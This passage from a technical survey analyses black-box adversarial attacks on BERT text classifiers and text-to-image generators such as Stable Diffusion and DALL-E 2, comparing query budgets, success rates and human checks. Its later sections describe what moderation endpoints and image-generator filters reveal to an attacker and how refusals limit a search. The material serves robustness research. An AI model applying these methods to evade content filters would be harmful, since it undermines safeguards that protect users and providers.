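At equal budgets, the hard-label attacks lead by even more. The last column has one figure per row because the five attacks share a random start, so it measures how often random synonyms fool BERT when the attacker can replace any number of words. With 50 queries on MR, the genetic attack's texts still had 31% of their words changed.

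Limits on the number of changed words have a large effect on success. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words, which allows a single replacement in a 20-word review. The table shows how often the hard-label genetic attack fooled BERT on MR under the rules of five papers:

| Test by | Query budget | Limit on changed words | Success rate |
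|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 10% | 26.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 | 10% as the base limit | 36.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | 25% | 65.8% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | none stated | 25% | 91.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 | none stated | 93.57% |

The fourth figure is calculated from the fall in accuracy from 86.0% to 7.4%. The copies of BERT were trained or downloaded separately for each paper, so some of the variation comes from differences between the target models. Even so, the same attack's success rate with 100 queries ranges from about a quarter of the reviews to more than nine tenths, depending mainly on how much of the text it may change.

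### Why TextFooler does badly on a small budget

TextFooler ranks the words before it replaces any, which takes 21 of the 50 queries for a 20-word review. The top-ranked word can have up to 50 synonyms, so the budget can run out before the attack has tested them all. On Yelp, ranking the words of an average review takes 153 of the 200 queries. This is why TextFooler's success rate rises steeply with the budget, while the hard-label attacks have little room left to improve.

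More queries would not close the whole gap on MR. When Jin and colleagues let TextFooler run to completion, it succeeded on 86.6% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, still below what the random start achieved with 50 queries. The two attacks targeted different copies of BERT, but the remaining difference is about what one would expect from an attack that rejects texts with low similarity to the original.

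TextFooler's perturbation rates are misleadingly low at small query budgets because they cover only the reviews it can fool quickly. With 50 queries on MR, it changed an average of 11.4% of the words in the 14% of reviews it fooled, while LBA changed 14.0% of the words in the 91% it fooled. TextFooler's average rises to 13.9% with 100 queries and 14.9% with 150, as it fools harder reviews. Assuming a larger budget doesn't change what the attack does to reviews it could already fool, the reviews it added between 50 and 100 queries had an average of 14.8% of their words changed, and those it added between 100 and 150 had 17.3%. Guo and colleagues partly allow for this by leaving an attack out of their quality comparison when its success rate is more than 20 points below the others'.

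LBA's average falls instead, from 14.0% to 12.1%, because it spends additional queries on improving texts that already fool the model. With 150 queries, it changes fewer words than TextFooler and succeeds on more reviews, so heavy edits can't be the only reason for its lead. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips and never puts an original word back. An attacker with scores could restore words too, and could use the scores to choose which to try first.

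LBA would also keep some of its lead under a limit on edits. On IMDB with 400 queries, its successful attacks changed 4.21% of the words on average, so at most 42.1% of them can have changed 10% or more. At least 57.9% of the successes, or about 51% of all reviews attacked, therefore had less than 10% of their words changed. With the same number of queries, TextFooler succeeded on only 40.3% of the reviews, regardless of how many words it changed. For short reviews, the averages are too high to support the same argument.

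TextFooler is also older than the hard-label attacks in the test: it dates from 2019 and TextBugger from 2018, while the hard-label attacks date from 2020 to 2026, and the later ones were designed to save queries. With 50 queries, TextBugger fooled the classifier on more than twice as many MR reviews as TextFooler, but it also introduced many more grammatical errors. A newer score-based attack designed for small query budgets would better test how much access to scores helps.

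The settings of an old attack can decide whether it beats a newer one. Yu and colleagues tested two score-based population attacks under the same limits as TextHacker. In their main comparison on IMDB, one of these, the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, succeeded on 50.9% of reviews, compared with TextHacker's 81.5%. In an appendix, they varied its population size. Its success rate was 35.5% with 30 texts per generation, because each generation used so many queries, and 88.2% with four. The version with four beat TextHacker's success rate but changed 9.4% of the words, compared with TextHacker's 3.4%.

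### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Guo and colleagues checked whether altered texts kept their meaning by asking GPT-4o to classify those that the hard-label attacks produced with the smallest budgets. GPT-4o gave the official label to 91.5% of the original MR reviews but to only 61% to 66% of the altered ones, depending on the attack. Because there are only two labels, a judge who recognised the sentiment of a third of the reviews and guessed the rest would do about as well. GPT-4o also rated at most 38% of any attack's texts as fully understandable.

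GPT-4o is also a classifier, so it may have misclassified some altered texts, as BERT did, even though their meaning hadn't changed. The human results suggest this isn't the main explanation. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered reviews from each attack, produced with 100 queries, and gave the original label 63% to 70% of the time. The paper doesn't report how the volunteers did on unaltered reviews. In a separate study by Zhu and colleagues, human judges agreed with the official label on only 81.2% of original MR reviews, so part of the shortfall is ordinary disagreement.

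Long reviews more often keep their original sentiment after an attack. On IMDB, GPT-4o gave the original label to 89% to 92% of the texts from four of the five attacks, close to its 93.3% on the originals. For the genetic attack, the figure was 61% for GPT-4o and 64.4% for the volunteers. The share of words changed doesn't explain this gap well. At the smallest budget, LeapAttack changed 19.9% of words and the genetic attack changed 22.9%, yet GPT-4o gave the original label to 88.9% of LeapAttack's texts.

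Maheshwary and colleagues had found much better agreement for the same genetic attack. Their evaluators gave the original label to 96% of the altered IMDB reviews and 92% of the altered SNLI sentence pairs. Neither figure covers MR, where a changed word has less context around it. The IMDB texts in that study also had fewer changes, with 3.1% of their words replaced. The texts the volunteers saw had about 20% of their words changed, because the attack had to stop after 700 queries. On MR, human agreement for the genetic attack was also higher when it had more queries. It was 79.0% with 2,000 queries and the 25% limit in a small study by Yu and colleagues, compared with 62.8% after 100 queries and no stated limit. With *LimeAttack*'s 10% limit, agreement on altered reviews was 76.7%, 4.5 points lower than on the originals, but the attack fooled BERT on only 29.2% of them.

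Multiplying the success rate by human agreement gives a rough estimate of how often an attack fools the model without changing the label a person would give. For MR with 100 queries, the estimate is 59% for the genetic attack and 66% for LBA. TextFooler's success rate at that budget is 51.9%, so it would stay behind even if readers agreed with every label. With 150 queries, the order is uncertain. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether TextFooler's texts kept their meaning, but the 92% agreement on short reviews in its original study would give it about 67%. LBA also reaches about 67% if its agreement stays at 70%. The 92% comes from different judges and a different target model, so the comparison shows only that LBA's 21-point lead in success rate could disappear after adjusting for human agreement.

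TextFooler's texts look worse when judges are asked a stricter question. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether the altered text was similar to the original, and the ratings averaged 0.91 on a 0-to-1 scale for MR. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that readers may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot's genetic attack 2.70, both well below their proposed minimum of 4. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in half of TextFooler's texts.

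They then looked for similarity thresholds that would satisfy human judges. The adjusted version of TextFooler accepts a synonym only if its word-vector similarity is at least 0.9 and the similarity of the whole text is at least 0.98, and it rejects new grammatical errors. Average ratings rose to around 4, but its success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB. Most of the loss came from the stricter threshold for single words, without which the success rate on MR was 52.9%.

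*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) retested TextFooler and the adjusted version with three measures of semantic similarity and an extensive human survey. It calls the attack success rate "fundamentally flawed and insufficient" because the rate does not show how loose the similarity constraint was. This objection applies more strongly to Guo and colleagues' hard-label figures, since those attacks have no minimum similarity.

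### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

For a fair comparison, both attacks would need the same target model, test texts, candidate synonyms, and limits on changed words and similarity. Morris and colleagues compared two score-based searches under TextFooler's constraints. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of MR reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%, so TextFooler's advantage in earlier published results had come from its looser constraints. But the genetic search used 3,226 queries per review and TextFooler's used 77. This experiment equalised the constraints but not the number of queries, while the test of LBA did the opposite.

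The experiments by Yu and colleagues come closer to a fair test because they give all attacks the same query budget and edit limit. Hard-label attacks did best on long reviews, but the score-based particle swarm was slightly ahead of TextHacker on MR (74.4% versus 73.1%). It was also ahead on all three sentence-pair datasets, where each attack had 500 queries. Population size alone could reverse the order on IMDB, so a fair test would also require tuning every attack for the query budget, using texts that don't appear in the final results.

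The query budget has to include the random start and any queries used for ranking. Equal query counts make for a fair comparison only if the service treats all queries alike, which may not hold when it penalises refused ones. Attacks that stop at the first success should be allowed to use their remaining queries to restore original words, as the hard-label attacks do. To avoid averages over different sets of texts, a paper could report the share of all test inputs for which an attack changes the classifier's label within the limits while human readers still assign the original one. The same readers would need to judge texts from both kinds of attack, along with unaltered texts to measure ordinary disagreement.

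Even then, TextFooler and LBA differ in much more than their access to scores, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the scores. A more direct test would run one search method twice, once with confidence scores and once with labels alone. LBA would suit this test because it uses flip counts to estimate the importance of each position, and an attacker with scores could use measured changes in confidence instead.

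## What serves as a score when the output is an image

A picture reveals far more than a label or a probability would, because it shows which objects the system drew, their colours and their arrangement. In the terms used for text classifiers, an attacker who gets only a picture still has less than hard-label access, because the reply contains neither a label nor a score. But the attacker can compute a score from the pictures to decide which of two altered prompts is closer to failure.

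### Turning pictures into a number

The usual choice is the CLIP score. As before, x is the original prompt and G(E(x′), s) is the image generated from an altered prompt x′ with seed s. Write h for CLIP's image encoder and g for its text encoder. The attacker generates N images and averages:

S(x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(h(G(E(x′), sᵢ)), g(x))

The formula compares the images with the original prompt x because the attacker wants to know whether they still show what the user asked for. The attacker then uses a fall in S to guide the search, as TextFooler uses a fall in the correct label's probability. Each score takes N queries, one per image, since computing the cosines requires none.

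Unlike a classifier's probability, which comes from the target model, a CLIP score comes from a separate model that makes its own mistakes. A search that lowers the score may find images that CLIP scores too low even though they show the right thing. One precaution is to evaluate the finished attack with a different model from the one that guided it.

### What random seeds cost

Suppose that the scores of single images from one prompt have a standard deviation σ of 0.03, and that two altered prompts differ by Δ = 0.01 in their true average score. With N images per prompt, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/N). For the gap to equal two standard errors, the attacker needs

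N = 8σ²/Δ² = 8 × 0.0009 / 0.0001 = 72

images per prompt, or 144 for one comparison. These numbers are invented, but the size of σ is plausible. Zhuang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.022 for clean prompts and 0.042 for prompts altered by their best attack, although these figures mix differences between prompts with differences between seeds.

Confirming a finished attack takes few images. The best attack by Zhuang and colleagues lowered the average score by 0.074, and a gap that large reaches two standard errors with two images per prompt. The search takes many more images because each step changes the score by much less. Ranking the words of a ten-word prompt by deleting them one at a time takes 11 queries if the target returns exact scores, but 792 if each text needs 72 images.

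If the service lets users choose the seed, the attacker can generate both prompts' images from the same seeds and compare them in pairs. When the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of images needed to 36 per prompt. The attacker then has to test the result on new seeds, since a prompt that fails with one set of seeds may work with another.

Noise also makes the best-scoring prompt in any comparison look better than it is. If five altered prompts are equally good and the attacker scores each on 15 images, the lowest of the five averages will be about 0.009 below the true value. To measure how much of an apparent improvement was luck, the attacker has to score the chosen prompt again on new images.

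### Comparing two sets of pictures

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao and colleagues built the randomness into the attack's objective. They treat a prompt c as defining a whole distribution of images, p(x | c), and look for a slightly altered prompt c′ that moves this distribution as far as possible:

maximise D(p(x | c′) ‖ p(x | c)) subject to d(c, c′) ≤ ε

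Here x is an image, D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and d measures the change to the text. The attacker can't compute either distribution, so they estimate D from a sample of images for each prompt.

One of their estimates is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a standard way to compare two samples using the average similarity of images within each set and between the sets. Because Gao and colleagues measure similarity as the cosine of two images' embeddings, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two sets' average embeddings, with each embedding scaled to length one before averaging. Suppose that every clean image has the embedding (1, 0) and every wrong image has (0, 1). A prompt that always fails scores 2, while one that fails on half the seeds has an average of (0.5, 0.5) and scores only 0.5. The measure therefore favours prompts that fail reliably,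 but it would not detect a change in the mix of images that left the average unchanged.

Another estimate is the t statistic from a two-sample test on the CLIP scores of the clean and altered images. This is the difference between the average scores divided by the standard error of that difference, so a value of 2 corresponds to the threshold in the seed calculation. A search that maximises t selects a moderate drop across all seeds over a larger but erratic one.

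The search ranks words as TextFooler does, by deleting each one, but it measures the resulting change in the images. It then tries five random character edits on the most important word, keeps the one that changes the images most, and continues with the next word until D passes a threshold or the search reaches its step limit.

Gao and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion with 100 prompts from each of four collections. The table gives results for edits that imitate typos and are guided by the t statistic.

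| Source of prompts | CLIP score before | CLIP score after | Character edits | Texts tried | Success by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 0.276 | 0.232 | 2.9 | 19.4 | 84.3% |
| DiffusionDB (prompts for image generators) | 0.292 | 0.227 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 76.6% |
| LAION-COCO (machine-written captions) | 0.275 | 0.217 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 80.2% |
| SBU (photo captions) | 0.250 | 0.197 | 3.0 | 21.2 | 84.3% |

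The fifth column, which the paper labels "query times", counts texts, and the system generates a batch of images for each text. The usual batch in the paper is 15 images. If the search used that size throughout, an attack took about 220 to 320 images, each of which would count as a separate query in an attack on a classifier. The paper also highlights "true query times" of under ten, which exclude the word-ranking step, although a service would charge for that step too. For one collection and one type of edit, the experiment took about three days on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, or about 43 minutes per prompt.

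Gao and colleagues had three people rate how well the pictures fitted the original prompt, and counted an attack as successful if the rating fell by more than one point. They excluded prompts whose rating rose by more than one point, which can only raise the success rate because those attacks had failed.

On 20 prompts from each of two collections, the t statistic, which uses several images, lowered CLIP scores more than an objective based on a single image did. Gao and colleagues also tried editing important-looking words at random instead of searching. Many of those prompts still produced correct pictures, though the paper doesn't say how many. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, it gives illustrated examples but no success rate.

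They avoided synonym swaps because these change the meaning of a prompt more than that of a review. When they guided PWWS and BERT-Attack with their own objective, BERT-Attack changed a white cat in the prompt to a green one, and PWWS replaced a chair with a person. An odd word can leave a film review's overall sentiment unchanged, but almost every noun and adjective in a prompt describes something that should appear in the picture, so a generator that draws a green cat is following the altered prompt correctly.

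### Searching for a chosen picture

An attacker who wants one particular wrong picture can compare images with images. In *RIATIG*, Liu and colleagues choose a target image y and look for a prompt x* that produces something similar, even though its wording is far from the target's description x_t:

maximise cos(h(G(x*)), h(y)) subject to D_t(x*, x_t) > η

D_t is one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' CLIP embeddings. The targets in the tests were everyday scenes, such as a clock or a bus, from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

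They use a genetic algorithm with image similarity as the fitness score, much as Alzantot and colleagues use the classifier's score for the target label. The algorithm starts with 300 variants of an unrelated sentence. In each generation it selects the 25 fittest texts as possible parents and produces 50 children, changing words through misspellings, look-alike characters and near-synonyms. It chooses which words to change by deleting words and measuring the effect on fitness. The paper doesn't give a total number of queries, but 20 generations after the first would need 1,300 images, plus those for the deletion tests.

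The fitness formula uses one image per text, so a lucky seed could easily mislead the search. But when Liu and colleagues ran each finished prompt ten times, every image passed the looser of their two tests of success. In both tests, a separate model called ViLT compares the image with 100 descriptions, one correct and 99 taken from randomly chosen other images. The correct description must rank in the top three to pass the looser test, or first to pass the stricter one. Random guessing would pass 3% or 1% of the time, but an image that only shows the right main object might also pass, because few of the other descriptions are likely to mention it.

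On the stricter test, the attack succeeded for 9 of 10 prompts on DALL-E mini, a small open model, and for all 10 on both DALL-E 2 and a public reimplementation of Google's Imagen. Ten successes out of ten could still occur with a true success rate as low as 69%. In a further test on DALL-E mini, the attack succeeded for 45 of 50 prompts. When Liu and colleagues replaced their word changes with random character edits, none of ten attacks on DALL-E mini succeeded.

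The DALL-E 2 result comes from a transfer attack. Each account had only 15 free credits, far too few for the search, so the search ran against an open reimplementation by the research group LAION, and only its results went to OpenAI's service.

TextFooler, guided by the same image similarity, failed on all ten prompts for each of the three systems. This is weak evidence about its strength as a search method, because it stays close to the meaning of the starting text, which here had nothing to do with the target picture.

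### Scoring the prompt instead of the picture

The seed doesn't affect the text encoder, so E(x′) is the same every time. An attacker who scores prompts by their embeddings avoids the noise and doesn't have to generate images. The best version of the query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm for 50 generations of 20 candidates, which took about 1,000 encoder evaluations and no images. Scoring as many candidates on 15 images each would take 15,000 images. An earlier attack that they cite sent the generator 10,000 queries for each prompt.

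Choosing the five appended characters with a genetic algorithm lowered the average CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 0.074, compared with 0.051 for a gradient method and 0.022 for greedy search. A variant of the attack aims to erase one object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. It embeds ten sentences with and without a mention of the object, subtracts each pair and keeps the embedding dimensions in which all ten differences have the same sign. It then pushes the prompt's embedding away from the original in those dimensions only. This lowered the CLIP score between the images and the object's name from 0.229 to 0.186, while random characters lowered it only to 0.223.

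Xia and colleagues' *CAHS-Attack* uses the same objective with a more elaborate search and a looser limit. A genetic algorithm first changes three characters inside the prompt. Each mutation either changes one of these characters again or restores it and changes another, so the number of changes stays at three. The attack then uses *Monte Carlo tree search* to choose three more characters to append. The search adds one character at a time, completes the string at random several times, and uses the resulting similarities to decide which branch to explore next. The standard method averages these trials, but *CAHS-Attack* also saves the best one because the most damaging strings may be rare.

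The tests used 1,000 long descriptions and 1,000 short prompts of the form "A photo of" plus an object, with 50 images for each. All three attacks minimise the text similarity shown in the table.

| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Short: text similarity | Short: CLIP score | Long: text similarity | Long: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 0.818 | 0.313 |
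| Zhuang and colleagues, genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| *CAHS-Attack* | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

Text similarity is a poor predictor of moderate changes in the image. The greedy attack reduced similarity to 0.721 on short prompts, but the CLIP score barely changed. On long prompts, the genetic attack reduced similarity to 0.797 with no effect on the CLIP score.

The large drop in CLIP score for *CAHS-Attack* comes more from where it makes its changes than from the tree search. On short prompts, the three changes inside the text lowered the score to 0.163 by themselves, while a searched suffix alone lowered it only to 0.259. When Xia and colleagues added a fixed three-character suffix to these internal changes, the score was 0.160, close to the full method's 0.149. If a prompt contains little besides the name of an object, three changed characters can make that name unreadable,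 and a person might not be able to tell what to draw either. The paper reports no human check of this.

Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's weakness lies mainly in its text encoder, but their attack targets only the encoder, so it can't compare the encoder with the rest of the system. Gao and colleagues tried to make that comparison using two objectives. One attacked only the encoder, and the other rewarded wrong pictures while keeping the text embedding close to the original. In one test, CLIP score fell by 0.21 points for each point of text similarity lost under the encoder attack, and by 0.46 under the other. The second objective favours a high ratio by design, so these figures don't measure how much each part contributes to the weakness. They do show that an attacker can spoil pictures while changing the text embedding less than an encoder attack would suggest.

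### Adding a classifier as judge

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues label each generated image by using CLIP to assign it to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attack succeeds if that class differs from the object named in the prompt. The loss has the same form as the one in ZOO, with CLIP's score for each class in place of the target's log probabilities. Du and colleagues don't need to estimate the gradient from queries, because they have full access to Stable Diffusion and can backpropagate from the classifier through the generator to the prompt.

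Words are discrete, so the attack gradually adjusts a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt. It may add or replace words, but it has to keep the noun for the wanted object. One penalty discourages text to which a language model assigns low probability, and another discourages changes of meaning. After 100 steps, the attack samples 100 candidate prompts and generates an image from each.

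The attack succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, compared with 79.2% and 41.4% for random changes. Repeated sampling may partly explain the high rate for random changes to short prompts. If one wrong image among 100 were enough for success, a prompt that fails on 3% of seeds would count as broken 95% of the time. The paper gives no failure rate for clean prompts for comparison. On long prompts, dropping both penalties raised success to 91.3% but lowered text similarity from 0.84 to 0.37.

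The objection about "a mild film" also applies to some of the successes. In one case, the original prompt asks for a bat and the system draws the animal. When the attack adds a second object from baseball to the prompt, the system draws a baseball bat, as many people would. Other cases are clearer errors. When a prompt names two objects, the one whose outline forms earlier in denoising can displace the other entirely, and two objects with similar outlines can merge into one.

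In Xia and colleagues' tests, this attack had an average CLIP score of 0.269 on short prompts and 0.331 on long ones, compared with 0.279 and 0.318 for clean prompts. By that measure the attack hardly worked, and on long prompts the images seemed to fit better. The paper doesn't specify whether the score used the original or the altered prompt, which matters a lot when the altered prompt names a second object. A classifier can also change its label when the wanted object is still partly visible, while the CLIP score falls only a little.

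Du and colleagues then sent some of the prompts to DALL-E 2 and the commercial generator Midjourney, without access to either model's internals. Their example images show that these errors can carry over, but they give no success rate.

### Feedback that explains a failure

*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) tests a newer kind of error, in which the meaning of words written inside an image may change the scene around them. Many image generators can now write requested words on a sign or label, and the words on a shop sign, for instance, might change how the street looks. The attacker controls the request but can't alter or inspect the model.

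The test first checks that the main prompt, with the field for the written words left empty, does not ask for the target content. This separates leakage from cases where the system is just following an explicit request. After the system generates an image, text-recognition software locates the writing, the test masks it out, and an evaluator looks for the target content in the rest of the image. The attack succeeds only if the content appears there.

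That outcome is binary, but an AI agent that revises the request between attempts can also use the image to see what went wrong. If the writing is unreadable, for example, the agent can choose a shorter text or a setting that makes it easier to render. A classifier's score measures only how far an attempt fell short, and reducing an image to a single CLIP score loses the information about what went wrong.

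### Whether an attack that uses CLIP is black-box

Surveys disagree on how to classify the attack by Zhuang and colleagues because the common definitions don't cover partial access. Zhang and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the target, including its architecture and parameters, and a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing of its internal mechanism and relies only on its output. An attacker who has the text encoder but not the rest of Stable Diffusion fits neither definition, yet their survey puts every attack in one of the two classes.

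There is a practical case for calling it black-box, because the attacker needs only a file that anyone can download, and the greedy and genetic versions don't use gradients. Xia and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they describe an attacker who has CLIP's encoder but not the "internal parameters or gradients" of Stable Diffusion.

But the encoder's parameters are internal to Stable Diffusion, and the generator gets all its information about the prompt through that encoder. The encoder's gradients are also available, and Zhuang and colleagues use them in one version of their attack.

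A more useful test is to imagine replacing the target's text encoder with an unrelated one. Gao and colleagues' MMD attack could run unchanged, because it uses CLIP only to compare generated images. Zhuang and colleagues' attack would become a transfer attack, with CLIP as the surrogate, and would succeed only if the two encoders produced similar errors.

The same test can distinguish two versions of one attack. Gao and colleagues' t statistic uses CLIP's text encoder only on the original prompt, which reveals nothing about how the target processes the altered one. Another of their objectives also embeds the altered prompt, using the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4. That objective can improve when the text embedding moves, even if the images haven't changed much, and it did far worse than the other objectives in their tests.

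| Attack | What guides the search | Parts of the target used | Images during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, MMD | difference between two sets of images | none | a batch per text, usually 15 |
| Liu and colleagues | similarity to a chosen image | none in the black-box tests | one per text |
| Zhuang and colleagues | similarity of text embeddings | text encoder | none |
| *CAHS-Attack* | similarity of text embeddings | text encoder | none |
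| Du and colleagues | classifier's margin | the whole model, with gradients | one per step, then one per candidate |

### A service that returns only a verdict

Suppose a service generates an image, compares it with the original request and returns only "matches" or "does not match". The attacker supplies the altered prompt but never sees the image. Each reply contains at most one bit, so this is hard-label access, even though the target is an image generator.

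The same prompt can still get different replies from one query to the next. Suppose single-image CLIP scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the service returns "matches" when the score is above 0.25. A clean prompt with an average score of 0.28 then matches only 84% of the time, so a single "does not match" doesn't prove that an attack worked. The decision boundary has to be defined by a probability, such as the point where half the images match, and an attack success rate needs a similar rule.

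An attacker can estimate that probability by repeating the query. This is the label-counting method of Ilyas and colleagues, except that the generator supplies the random noise. To distinguish average scores of 0.28 and 0.27 by two standard errors, the attacker would need about the following number of replies per prompt:

| What the service returns | Replies per prompt |
|---|---|
| the image | 72 |
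| a verdict, with the threshold at 0.275 | 112 |
| a verdict, with the threshold at 0.25 | 146 |
| a verdict, with the threshold at 0.20 | 1,500 |

With a threshold near the two averages, hiding the image only raises the number of queries by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. Against the deterministic image classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, each gradient estimate took 50 times as many queries without the score. The increase is smaller here because even an attacker who sees the images has to average over seeds. It grows quickly when the threshold is far from the averages, since nearly every reply is "matches". If the service always uses the same seed, repeating a query reveals nothing new, and the attacker faces an ordinary hard-label problem.

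An attacker who also has the service's text encoder could skip most of this by finding an altered prompt without any queries and using the verdict only to confirm it. If that prompt's average score were 0.203, three queries would all return "does not match" about 83% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the clean prompt. The term "hard-label" describes only the service's replies, which are the same whether or not the attacker has the encoder.

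## What deployed services and their content filters reveal

Papers on hard-label attacks often describe their setting as the realistic one, arguing that deployed services return no scores and attackers can't get them any other way, so success rates measured with scores overstate the danger. Brendel and colleagues made the claim about deployed services in 2017, and Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, still thought it unclear whether any security-critical system would return confidence scores. Readers can check whether services return scores directly in the providers' documentation.

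### Which services return scores

OpenAI and Microsoft both offer classifiers that other companies use to check content, and both return more than a label. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and accepts text and images. It returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories (such as harassment or violence), and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the input falls into each category. Six of the categories apply to images. Developers can also request these scores for both the prompt and the answer when they generate text with a language model. The scores don't block the answer, so the developer has to decide how to use them.

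Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service grades content by severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The grade describes how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, rather than a probability. According to Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, a 2023 reference for programmers, the text classifier returns four levels by default and eight on request. The guardrails for models hosted on Microsoft's Foundry platform also grade these four categories, from "safe" to "high".

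The two companies' image generators reveal less. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a refusal may name the stage at which the filter acted and a broad category, "without exposing internal classifier labels or scores". Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models* shows one error message for a blocked prompt and another for a filtered image, and neither includes a category. Its sample replies are dated October 2023, so refusals from newer models may have different wording.

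| Service | What the reply contains | Kind of information | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation of text and images | flag, categories, confidence from 0 to 1 | numeric scores | undated, as of November 2026 |
| OpenAI, text generation with moderation requested | generated text, with scores for prompt and answer | numeric scores | undated, as of November 2026 |
| Microsoft, moderation of text | level 0 to 7, or 0, 2, 4 or 6, per category | severity bands | November 2025 |
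| Microsoft, moderation of images | level 0, 2, 4 or 6 per category | severity bands | November 2025 |
| Microsoft, Foundry guardrails | safe, low, medium or high per category | severity bands | undated |
| OpenAI, image generation | image, or refusal that may name stage and category | named categories | undated, as of September 2026 |
| Microsoft, image generation | image, or refusal that shows the stage | reason for refusal | April 2026 |
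| An app that follows OpenAI's advice on messages to users | image, or a generic refusal | bare refusal | undated, as of September 2026 |

The first premise is therefore false for these moderation classifiers, but it holds for the two image generators. Two providers are too few to show which practice is more common. Debenedetti and colleagues' own work includes another counterexample, an attack on a commercial detector of sexual images that returned a score from 1 to 5. They reduced the score to a label by counting 4 and 5 as refusals.

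### Between a score and a label

Severity bands give an attacker something between score-based and hard-label access. Suppose the toy classifier reported p(positive) as one of eight equal bands, numbered 0 to 7. Merging neighbouring bands in pairs then gives four levels, as in Microsoft's shorter scale:

| Text | p(positive) | Eight levels | Four levels | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a warm and funny film" | 0.881 | 7 | 6 | positive |
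| "a mild and funny film" | 0.750 | 6 | 6 | positive |
| "a warm and comical film" | 0.690 | 5 | 4 | positive |
| "a mild and comical film" | 0.475 | 3 | 2 | negative |

With eight levels, the attacker can tell that both single swaps help and that "comical" helps more than "mild". With four levels, "mild" seems to have no effect, but the attacker can still see that "comical" helps. The label shows neither effect. A service that rounds its scores therefore hides small improvements first, and how many it hides depends on where the band edges fall.

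OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and warns developers that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration. An attack tuned on one version may therefore fail on a later one.

### Who reads the reply

A moderation classifier returns its scores to the developer who calls it, but someone who posts on that developer's website may learn only whether the post appeared. OpenAI likewise advises most developers who use its image generator to show users a generic message and keep the details for logs and support. The same classifier can therefore give a developer score-based access and the developer's users hard-label access, so a claim about realistic access has to specify whether the attacker is the developer or a user.

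Published threat models differ on what a service reveals. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a user who sees only decisions, on a platform that logs queries and can slow or disable the user's access. Zhang and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any output, whether a score, an image or a refusal.

The second premise, that attackers can't get scores elsewhere, is weaker than the first. If a platform uses a commercially available classifier, a user may be able to buy access to it and see its scores. This gives score-based access to the platform's filter only if the platform uses the same version and adds no rules of its own. Otherwise, the purchased classifier is a surrogate, and its scores may lead the attack in the wrong direction. An attacker can also estimate a score by counting labels over repeated queries, and some language models will give a confidence level when asked.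 With an image generator, the attacker can score pictures with CLIP, but only when the generator returns them.

### When the reply is a picture or a refusal

A filtered image generator can return two kinds of reply. Let A(x′) = 1 if the prompt filter rejects the prompt x′, and B(y) = 1 if the image filter rejects the image y. Both are 0 otherwise. With y = G(E(x′), s), the reply is

r(x′, s) = refusal, if A(x′) = 1 or B(y) = 1
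r(x′, s) = y, otherwise

If the service names the stage, there are two kinds of refusal, one for each filter.

When a service refuses a prompt, it returns no image, so the attacker can't compute a CLIP score or tell which of two refused prompts came closer to passing. If the refusal names a category, the attacker learns which rule the filter applied but still can't rank prompts refused under the same rule. While prompts are being refused, the attacker therefore has hard-label access at best.

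Refusals also complicate ordinary robustness tests, because a filter can reject a harmless prompt. Suppose a tester requests ten images, the image filter withholds four, and the other six have an average CLIP score of 0.27. If the tester leaves out the refusals, the result is close to the average for clean prompts in the study by Zhuang and colleagues. Counting each refusal as zero lowers the average to 0.162, well below the 0.203 that their best attack achieved.

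Both figures reflect the filter as well as the generator. The filter removed images because of their content, so the remaining six are not a random sample, and scoring the missing images as zero would rate pictures the tester never saw. Reporting the share of refusals separately is safer, though refusals can be difficult to count. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that a request for several images sometimes returns fewer without explanation.

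Refusals from the two filters also provide different information. The prompt filter runs before the generator, so its refusal depends only on the text and should be the same for every seed. The refusal shows how the filter classifies the wording, but not what the generator would have produced.

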